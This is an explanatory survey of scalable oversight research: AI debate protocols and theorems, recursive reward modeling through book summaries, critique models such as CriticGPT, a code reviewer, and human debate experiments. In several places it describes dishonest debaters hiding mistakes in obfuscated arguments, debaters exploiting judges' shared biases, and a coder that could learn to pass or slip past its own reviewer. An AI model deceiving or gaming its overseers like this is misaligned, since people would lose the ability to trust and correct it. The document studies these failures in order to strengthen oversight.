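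In practice, the debaters must be able to write out the complete argument in steps a person could check. The argument can be much too long for one person to read, but it must be small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument this short. Experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of something they could never prove to a layperson step by step.

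The PSPACE theorem still holds after the experiments, because it applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best strategy might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano showed that people debating in ordinary language could create this problem frequently, on questions unrelated to cryptography. Their finding made the problem hard to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity, and theorists began to look for proofs that covered debaters with limited computing power.

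It's surprising that such a small experiment had this effect. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a later study of debates between people, describes it as a small-scale attempt to find the limits of optimal debate using tricky questions. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their obfuscated arguments, so they couldn't say how often a strong opponent would fail. But they needed only a few convincing examples to show that a tactic exists.

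Having an explanation for the failure also helped. When Ought's relays struggled, defenders of amplification could reply that the teams were too small and had too little time. That reply doesn't work for debate, because a longer argument gives the liar more places to hide a mistake. More capable debaters might be better at hiding mistakes as well as finding them.

### Writing out the whole argument

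One solution is to work within the limit. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The debaters can consult it too, and their access represents what an AI has learned about how people would judge something. Only the judge's questions go to an actual person, so the number of questions the judge asks measures how much human time training requires.

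Alice writes out her whole argument, with every step small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads it and points to a wrong step, which the judge then checks. Alice can no longer hide a mistake in an unstated part of the argument. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, she would have to write out a check of every range of numbers, which would take far longer than any debate.

The method is called "doubly efficient" because both the judge and the honest debater need only a modest amount of computation. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the method guarantees that a dishonest debater gains no advantage even from exponentially greater resources.

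The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that the debaters can no longer go straight to the point in dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that writes software. Ideally, a reviewer would question one function and the coder would defend it, until they disagreed only about which version of a library was in use, which a person could quickly look up. In doubly-efficient debate, the coder instead has to document in advance how and why every part of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. The debaters have to produce and read every step, even though the judge may need to check only one.

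### Estimating doubt instead of finding the mistake

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits a problem into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. The debaters can again focus on one part of the argument, but Bob no longer has to find the mistake.

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the question into a few subclaims.
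3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until human judgment settles the last one.

In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates conflict with his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and Bob loses whatever she gains. The stakes rise each round, so the final comparison with human judgment counts the most.

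Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number has no factors and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob knows from the fast test that a factor exists. He says that exactly one range contains the smallest factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it, so he gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90 percent. To earn a large reward, Alice would have to pick the range where the claim is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which one that is. If she picks any other range, Bob is off by ten percentage points, and if they split that range into ten again, he will be off by only one.

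So when neither debater can locate the mistake, Bob wins, which reverses the outcome in the RSA example. The theorem has two parts:

- **An honest Alice can win.** This holds against any Bob, however much computing power he has, if she can split the problem into subclaims that she can answer and if the argument is stable.
- **Bob can stop a dishonest Alice.** On average over many questions, he can hold her reward down with computing power not much greater than hers, even if her argument is unstable and her subclaims are too hard to settle.

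To prove the second part, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. A learning algorithm adjusts his probabilities until she can't distinguish them from the truth. If Alice makes q subclaims at a time, the computation grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q). The exponential factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so q has to stay small.

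### Why some true arguments lose

Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Let ε be the largest probability that any one subanswer is wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way in which the errors could occur together,

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

An argument with a low ρ is robust. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and 66 of 99 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority would be overturned at most about 4 percent of the time, however the errors were related, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, one wrong study is enough to overturn the majority, and ρ is 50. A proof with 100 steps that all have to be correct has a ρ of 100.

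Bob can defeat a fragile argument, one that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right, by expressing a little doubt about every step, even if all the steps are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish a true but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. They add that people should be suspicious of conclusions that rest on such arguments. Alice also needs to find only one stable argument for her answer, even if many fragile ones exist.

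Barnes and Christiano had anticipated this solution in 2020, when they wrote that a judge could trust an argument that stays correct unless it has many flaws. They doubted that this would be enough, because many important decisions lack such arguments. Their honest arguments about physics depended on long series of steps, so the method might reject the correct answers to the questions that exposed the problem.

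The guarantee is also weaker than the original one because Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. The theorem therefore describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Under the theorem's assumptions, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at any such equilibrium, but she may still get some wrong. The theorem does not establish whether training reaches such an equilibrium, which researchers have since tried to find out with real models.

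The signal for that training could be weak. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. If ρ is 4 and there are five splits, the guaranteed average is 1/4,096, while the reward for the last round alone can be as high as 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still see an advantage in a known threshold, because developers could tell from Alice's average reward whether training had succeeded.

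The paper's proof was meant to deal with undetected mistakes in long arguments. An early version had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, then joined the paper as authors.

### How many human judgments a debate needs

In 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits the problem and states an answer to each part. If Bob shows that her argument is too fragile, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of her answers at random, and they continue with that one.

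Bob gives each subclaim a weight and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum equals ρ, so if Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. With 66 supporting studies out of 99, he can pick one of the 66 at random and will have about a 1 in 4 chance of catching her.

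He doesn't need to know which study is wrong, only to understand how the argument fits together, which is a much more realistic requirement than unlimited computing power. The honest strategy also works for either player whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question, not only on average. The researchers expect this to make training more stable, but their paper is entirely theoretical.

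Bob has to be lucky at every level. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, a single debate may have only a 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false answer. Catching it 99 percent of the time would take about 4,700 debates, each ending in one human judgment. That is still far fewer judgments than checking everything would require, since splitting each claim into 99 subclaims over five levels would end in about 9.5 billion claims.

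The researchers also prove that no other method can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Bob and the judge together have to consult human judgment a number of times proportional to ρ^d to find a flaw reliably. This count includes judgments that Bob predicts himself, so a real person might have to answer fewer questions. Theorists would have to assume more about how people make judgments to avoid this limit.

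The result is much less encouraging than the logarithmic bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in February 2026, mostly because the debaters in that earlier proof are unlimited, so Bob can take the judge straight to the mistake. The earlier proof left open whether the judge could read so little if the debaters were limited.

### Judges with blind spots

All these proofs assume that human judgments are correct. But if people consistently make the same mistake, a debater can learn to steer every argument towards it. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debate is vulnerable to this.

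Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, when nobody knows which ones. In his protocol, Alice tries to prove a statement, and Bob may change some of the judge's answers in his own favor. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on the answers Bob changed. Like the stability condition, the protocol favors arguments with plenty of independent support. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments could check, but it isn't clear how anyone would decide what fraction to assume, a question Wei Dai raised in response.

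Voudouris suggests juries as a partial remedy. If each of three jurors independently has a 20 percent chance of getting a question wrong, the majority will be wrong only about 10 percent of the time. But if a question exploits a common bias and each juror has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong 65 percent of the time, and the majority of a seven-person jury will be wrong 71 percent of the time. Adding jurors therefore makes the result worse on the questions that a dishonest debater would choose.

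Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested juries on questions about science and technology. After reading a debate, groups of people who weighted their votes by confidence improved from 45.8 to 65.3 percent accuracy, while individual judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. The researchers also gave copies of one language model a false belief. When most of a jury held that belief, voting didn't correct it, and juries of seven did no better than juries of three. The debaters had fixed positions and weren't trained against these judges, so the experiment didn't test whether debaters would learn to look for biases that the judges share.

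### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, sets out what such an argument would need if a developer had trained an AI agent through debate. It is openly incomplete and lists problems that researchers would have to solve before a developer could make that argument.

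The case rests on four main claims, and the second has two requirements that depend on quite different evidence.

| Claim | What it requires | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Training that explores enough to find strong arguments | Experimental in part: models can learn to debate, but a guarantee of sufficient exploration is still an open problem |
| Doing well in the game means that the agent is mostly honest | A solution to obfuscated arguments | Theoretical, and only for stable arguments |
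| The same claim | Good human judgment | Unsupported for tasks beyond human scale: the jury experiment used simple factual questions |
| The agent will not become much less honest in use | Continued training during deployment | Unsupported |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | Uses in which no single mistake is disastrous | Unsupported in general: developers would have to show it for each use |

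In a summary of the sketch, its authors distinguish outer alignment (rewarding the right behavior) from inner alignment (the system actually learning to behave that way). They argue that debate could solve outer alignment if combined with good human input, sufficient exploration and a solution to obfuscated arguments. They rely on continued training for inner alignment, and only where the stakes are low.

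The argument depends mostly on the second claim, because an agent could also become good at the game by learning to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that training with current models and debate protocols leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the players. They prevented it with limits of up to 150 words, but a critic with so little space may be unable to explain a subtle error. *Cognitive Science*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, still lists systematic human error as a problem for researchers to solve.

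A low average error rate may also not be enough. An agent that is honest on 99.9 percent of questions will still give 1,000 dishonest answers in a million, and a guarantee that holds only on average allows these to be the answers that matter most. If the agent is summarizing documents, its developers can find the bad answers later and retrain it, but retraining does not help if one of those answers has already persuaded a company to release a dangerous system.

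## Recursive reward modeling in practice: book summaries and written critiques

Amplification and debate each came with a small experiment in 2018, but recursive reward modeling was only a research plan. More than a year later, Jan Leike said in the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) that the recursive part was still "only in the idea stage". His team at DeepMind first wanted to know how well reward modeling worked without recursion, and how errors build up when imperfect models help train other models.

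It was also hard to find a task for testing recursive reward modeling. The task had to be easy enough for the AI systems of the time but too hard for a person to evaluate without assistants. Leike considered chess, where the researchers would pretend that no program could tell who had won. An assistant might color the squares under attack to help an amateur judge whether a position was checkmate. But Leike thought another chess-playing system wouldn't impress anyone, and that easier experiments could teach much the same lessons.

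Leike expected people to write the first decompositions by hand. To evaluate a computer chip design, an expert would list what matters, such as speed and heat, and the researchers would train an assistant to report on each. He guessed that this could work for three to five levels, after which people would no longer know how to split up the evaluation.

### Summaries of summaries

Leike then moved to OpenAI, where he and Paul Christiano managed the team that made the first large attempt at recursive reward modeling. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarize novels. Labelers, the paid workers who supplied the human feedback, needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. GPT-3 couldn't read a whole book, because it could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or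 parts of words) at a time.

The researchers got around both limits with a fixed procedure:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens. An average book yields about 200 of them.
2. The model summarizes each passage, with summaries of the preceding passages for context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result.
4. The model keeps summarizing groups of summaries until only one is left, usually after two more rounds.

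A single model wrote the summaries at every level. It first learned to imitate summaries that labelers had written, then trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with labelers choosing between pairs of its summaries. The researchers started with the opening passages of each book and moved to higher-level summaries once the lower-level ones looked reasonable.

Above the lowest level, the labelers judged summaries of summaries. They saw the same dozen or so short summaries as the model, along with two attempts to condense them, and chose the better attempt without reading the book. Reading and summarizing a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks, so in the time it took to collect 100,000 human examples, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

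The researchers still needed people who had read the books to judge the final summaries. They chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. On average, the best model's summaries scored much lower than the labelers' summaries, which averaged about 6. Just over 5 percent of the model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15 percent got a 5.

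The summaries often read like lists of events. In one summary of Barack Obama's memoir, by a model trained only to imitate, Obama "introduces Laura", who has breast cancer, but the summary never explains who she is. Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because they accumulated mistakes from every level. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal.

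The labelers at the next level could not catch this because they checked each summary against the summaries below it. A summary that correctly mentioned a dance would have looked inaccurate to them.

Training on the higher levels brought little benefit. A model trained only to summarize a book's opening passages and combine those summaries into the first higher-level summary did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain the drop or rule out a bug. They suggested, among other explanations, that labelers agreed less often when working from incoherent summaries, which would make the training signal worse at higher levels, the kind of accumulating error Leike had wanted to study.

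### How much of the recursion was left?

Wu and colleagues say that their method for summarizing books counts as recursive reward modeling if we regard the lower-level summaries as help for the person evaluating the higher-level ones. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the work this way and calls it the "first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques".

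This is a generous reading. In the 2018 proposal, assistants help a person judge somebody else's novel. In the book study, the model summarizes the lower-level summaries, and nobody asks the labelers whether the new summary is faithful to the book. The researchers changed what was being evaluated so that people could judge it unaided.

Wu and colleagues had considered a version closer to the proposal, in which labelers would have judged each summary against the whole stretch of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as a guide and going back to the text when something looked wrong. They thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors. They didn't build it because their models couldn't take in enough text, and because it would have complicated both the software and the labelers' work.

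The fixed splitting is a smaller departure, since Leike had expected hand-written decompositions. But he had imagined an expert listing what matters about a particular task, whereas this program split every book the same way. A passage summary may leave out a clue in a detective story because the clue looks trivial until the last chapter. It may also miss a couple's growing resentment, even if that is the book's main theme, because the resentment shows only in details too small to include.

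Some people who followed alignment research closely weren't sure that the study belonged to it. One reader, commenting online, had assumed that the motive was to make models more capable. A member of the team replied that they had mainly intended it as a first experiment in recursive oversight. The method needed little or no additional human data for longer books, and an oversight method must have that property to work on tasks too large for any person. But the team member conceded that applying a model that could read only short passages at a time to a whole book was more about capabilities, and that a study of oversight would do better to use the longest text the model could handle.

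In retrospect, the same person thought the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated decompositions. For example, if a character appears in chapter two but not in the summary of chapter one, the summarizer should be able to ask who this is and get an answer from a model that has read chapter one. The person also predicted in the reply that the fixed method would produce worse summaries than training a model directly on whole books, which is a problem for competitiveness.

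The labelers in this study were limited only by time, since any of them could have judged a summary properly after two days of reading. The study therefore shows that people can supervise very long tasks in pieces, with some loss of quality. It provides much less evidence about supervising tasks that people can't understand.

### Critics that help people find flaws

Many of the same researchers later built an assistant that did help with evaluation. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model both to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, the model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the story is actually set in the video game Minecraft.

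The model learned both tasks by imitating labelers, without reinforcement learning. The researchers then asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. Labelers who saw critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78 percent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 percent for labelers working alone.

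Most of the additional flaws were minor, and labelers might have accepted bad criticisms. So the researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Labelers working alone found it 27 percent of the time, and those given critiques found it 45 percent of the time. The share of criticisms that the summary's writer considered valid was almost the same with critiques (71 percent) as without (73 percent). Critiques helped, but labelers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, on a task that took people about ten minutes at most.

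Leike recommended this test in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* as a general way to measure progress. Researchers put a subtle flaw in a real answer and see whether people find it with and without an assistant. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they have a known right answer for a task that otherwise has none. The result still depends on whether the planted flaws resemble the ones a model would produce, and Leike admitted that people may plant flaws that are too easy to find.

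### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can help only with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could detect flaws that they didn't state. They chose the better of two answers in two ways. In one, the model gave the probability that each answer was flawed, and they kept the answer with the lower probability. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and they kept the answer with the less serious criticism.

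With summaries, the model's own probabilities picked out better answers than its critiques did, and the gap was about the same for larger models. This suggests that the models had information about flaws that their critiques left out. Alternatively, a model might recognize the style of a labeler whose summaries are usually poor and rate the summary lower without having found anything wrong with it. On two simpler tasks, adding numbers and answering questions about a text, the critiques did better, partly because a perfect checker removed the invalid ones.

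If the gap is real, it matters most once training begins, because the summarizer could learn to make the kinds of mistakes that the critic leaves out of its critiques.

### CriticGPT and the inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) moved from summaries to code and used reinforcement learning to train its critic, CriticGPT, a model in OpenAI's GPT-4 family. For most of the training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and explained what was wrong. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code to provide the training signal.

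CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers, who came from the pool of contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63 percent of the time on code with errors ChatGPT had made by itself.

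The second figure is a better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs. It is still imperfect, because the test included only natural errors that a person had already noticed.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and complained about trivial ones more often than people did, at a rate McAleese and colleagues call "still quite high". Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques found about as many real problems as the model alone and made fewer false complaints, though still more than people working without it.

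Recursive reward modeling starts with an assistant whose work people can judge unaided, but the contractors who ranked critiques of code gave good feedback largely because they already knew where the inserted bug was. They relied on this knowledge even though a critic seems a good candidate for the first assistant, since checking a reported bug should be easier than finding one. When they ranked critiques of code without an inserted bug, they agreed less often, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse. Inserting bugs is still a sensible way to train a critic, because it is easier to break code than to find every fault in it.

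McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first labeler had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem seriously lowered the rating. When a second labeler rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, only 6 percent got similarly low ratings. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, but they suggest that CriticGPT could direct people to mistakes they had missed.

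### From a team of assistants to one critique

The 2018 proposal gave the person evaluating a novel a team of specialized assistants, whereas CriticGPT is a single assistant that writes one list of criticisms. Because the evaluation isn't divided up, no one has to make sure that the parts cover everything, but there is still no guarantee that CriticGPT has checked all of the work. The person can't ask it questions, and no opponent disputes its false criticisms.

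The narrower version works on any answer without a new decomposition for each task, and researchers can measure its benefit by counting the flaws that people find. Both critique studies used it to measure whether help improves human judgment, but neither then trained the summarizer or the coder on the improved judgments.

McAleese and colleagues explain that this would have been too expensive. They assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, models trained on their feedback will write better code, but gave a reason this might be false. A critic may remove some human biases but introduce consistent ones of its own, which a model can learn to exploit during training. They call critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling and say they don't know whether it can be used for the rest.

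### Is it easier to judge a critique than to write one?

The next step would be to critique the critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether critiquing gets easier at each level. They recruited 32 graduates in China and gave them multiple-choice questions from exams in English, Chinese, mathematics and reasoning. Some answered the questions directly. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third group read the two answers and two critiques before answering.

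Accuracy rose at every stage, and people usually took no longer. But someone writing a critique of critiques can draw on four earlier attempts, so Wen and colleagues also compared critiques of critiques with a majority vote among ordinary critiques that took about the same total effort.

| Test | Answer alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques, similar effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
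| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

The second level scored zero to four percentage points higher than the vote. Each test had 64 questions, so the largest difference is fewer than three questions. Wen and colleagues regard the results as support for recursion, but most of the improvement over answering alone also appears when people write ordinary critiques and vote.

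They then replaced the human answers and critiques with ones from two Qwen language models, and used harder questions that the models answered better than the participants did. On mathematics, people alone got 43.8 percent right and the larger model got 63.3 percent. People who read the model's answers got 68.8 percent, and those who also read its critiques got 70.3 percent. With one more level of critique, accuracy fell to 65.6 percent. The extra level lowered human accuracy in three of the four combinations of two tests and two model sizes.

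So people with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, at least on these questions. But the researchers had removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. The questions it always got wrong include the cases that matter most for oversight, where the AI makes the same mistake every time and its critiques may repeat it.

Models did poorly when they had to judge their own critiques without a person. When a mid-sized Qwen model had one right answer and one wrong answer, it ended up with the right one 55.5 percent of the time, not much better than chance. When both answers were wrong, it recovered the right answer about 1 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues didn't train any of these models to write critiques, so better critics might do better. The lack of training also meant that no critic had learned to mislead the person reading its critiques.

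### Critics in everyday use

The technology site The Decoder reported in 2024 that OpenAI planned to use models like CriticGPT when people evaluated answers for ChatGPT's training. OpenAI's most detailed later account, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), describes a product, a code reviewer trained as part of OpenAI's programming system, Codex. The researchers say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, whereas CriticGPT was given only a short piece of code.

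By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change proposed inside the company. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments on internal work.

The reviewer deliberately lets some bugs pass, because programmers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a positive expected value:

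P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would waste 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth making only if it has more than a 29 percent chance of being right. A reviewer following this rule would not mention a problem it considers 20 percent likely, even though a developer training a model might want to know about it.

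OpenAI therefore uses different checks in training. These are automated, can use extra information about the task, and are designed to catch as many errors as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a coder trained too hard against such a check may learn overcautious or stylized habits that help it pass. So AI helps judge AI during Codex's training, but their account doesn't describe people using a critic to judge the coder's work, as they would in recursive reward modeling.

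In a talk of the same title, Trębacz says that even experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a review comment was correct when the code wasn't their own. Several times, Trębacz dismissed a comment and then found, after an hour of investigation, that the reviewer was right. This is evidence against the idea that anyone can easily check a bug once somebody has pointed it out. It also makes the 52.7 percent an uncertain measure of accuracy, since programmers may ignore correct comments or act on wrong ones.

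The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss its own characteristic mistakes or learn to write code that passes its own review. OpenAI looks for signs of this by comparing how often programmers act on the reviewer's comments. They acted on 46 percent of comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53 percent of comments on human changes. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but these figures cover only the problems it reported, so they would not show whether it had learned to overlook a certain kind of bug.

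### Has anyone trained a second level?

In Leike's talk, level one covers tasks that people can evaluate reliably without help, and each higher level covers tasks for which they need an assistant from the level below. A critic that people can judge unaided belongs to level one, and a coder trained on judgments that people made with the critic's help would belong to level two.

| Study | What the assistant did | Was anything trained at level two? |
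|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Summarized smaller parts of the book | Yes, if shortening the text counts as help with evaluation |
| Saunders and colleagues | Listed flaws in summaries | No; they suggest it as a next step |
| McAleese and colleagues | Listed bugs in code | No; they assume that better judgments would produce a better coder |
| Wen and colleagues | Criticized answers and other critiques | No; they trained nothing |
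| Trębacz and colleagues | Reviewed proposed code changes | They don't report it |

None of these studies reports training a critic on judgments that people made with help from another trained critic. The book study comes closest to several levels of training, but going beyond the first two levels helped little. In the talk on code review, Trębacz suggests that programmers' reactions could provide extra training signals for recursive reward modeling, but describes this as an opportunity rather than something OpenAI had already done.

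From level two upward, people also have to know when to trust the assistant, because it does work they can't check directly. This problem didn't arise in any of these experiments. Leike worried that a capable system might be better than its overseers at recognizing which tasks were beyond them, and could then do anything on those tasks. Even a single bug report could require another level if the only proof of the bug is a test too complicated for a person to check without an assistant.

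Leike also thought that level two alone "would get us very far". Researchers could test this without a tall hierarchy of assistants by training one coding model on judgments that people make with a critic's help and another on unaided judgments, then comparing the code. McAleese and colleagues called this comparison the ideal evaluation in 2024, but did not run it because of the cost.

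## Debate tests in which the judge knows less or is a weaker model

Most debate experiments since 2022 have also kept costs fairly low by not training models. People or existing language models argue for different answers, and researchers count how often a judge picks the right one. These experiments need questions that the researchers can answer and the judge can't answer without help.

### Stories that take too long to read

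Researchers at New York University found such questions in reading comprehension. Their dataset, QuALITY, contains multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. On the harder questions, most people who had 45 seconds with the text chose a wrong answer, while everyone who had unlimited time chose the right one. For a debate, researchers keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign one to each debater.

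In the first test, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one answer or the other. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The writers earned ten cents each time they persuaded a judge of a right answer and fifty cents for a wrong one, because a wrong answer is harder to defend.

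The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to decide and could search the story as they read. Adding quotations helped them, but adding arguments to the quotations didn't. Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, accuracy was 62.5 to 70.2 percent with the story alone, 72.3 to 74.0 percent with quotations added, and 67.7 to 71.7 percent with quotations and arguments.

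The writers of those arguments never replied to each other, though rebuttal is a large part of what debate is supposed to offer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore paid writers to add rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The 16 judges had up to five minutes per decision and could decline to answer. They were right 72.2 percent of the time with arguments and rebuttals, less than the 74.8 percent they scored with only the story and quotations. The difference was not statistically significant.

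The judges in both experiments could look at the story, so they did not have to trust the two people arguing, one of whom was misleading them. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a survey after the first experiment said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

### Hiding the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues withheld the story from the judge. The 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. Software highlighted the quotations to show the judge that they were word for word. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

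Judges gave a probability for each answer, and their score depended on p, the probability they gave the right one, and t, the number of times they had asked for another round:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who says 50–50 at the start scores −1. One who asks for two more rounds and becomes 90 percent sure scores about −0.25 if right and −3.4 if wrong. The rule therefore penalizes misplaced confidence heavily and long debates slightly.

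The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge knows which answer the adviser is defending, but not whether it is right. A dishonest adviser can't refuse to answer questions, because that would reveal the dishonesty. Advisers could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge could receive the same amount of text in both setups.

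| Who argued | Judge's accuracy in debate | Judge's accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

When people did the arguing, debate had a ten-percentage-point advantage over consultancy. If debate had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time, so the 250 sessions provide modest evidence. Debates were also shorter. The average score was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies, so consultancy judges would have scored higher on average by answering 50–50 immediately.

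The reasons for the judges' mistakes are more informative than the averages. In 52 percent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. An opposing debater could have quoted it. In 46 percent of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater had better evidence available but didn't use it.

GPT-4 was bad at both debating and advising. It kept repeating quotations, and as an adviser it defended wrong answers so poorly that judges were right more often when it was lying (87 percent) than when it was honest (74 percent). Adding an opponent does little to help judges who can already tell when an adviser is lying.

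Michael and colleagues changed the setup of the 2022 experiments by hiding the story from judges, letting debates run longer and allowing judges to ask questions, so we can't tell from their result alone which change mattered.

### Better debaters, and something like training

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories with language models as debaters. Each debate had three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. A program checked every quotation against the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those that matched.

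| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters, and these debates also had a fixed length. The most plausible reason debate helped here and not in 2022 is therefore that the story was hidden from the judges. However, Parrish and colleagues had also used a harder comparison, testing arguments against quotations alone.

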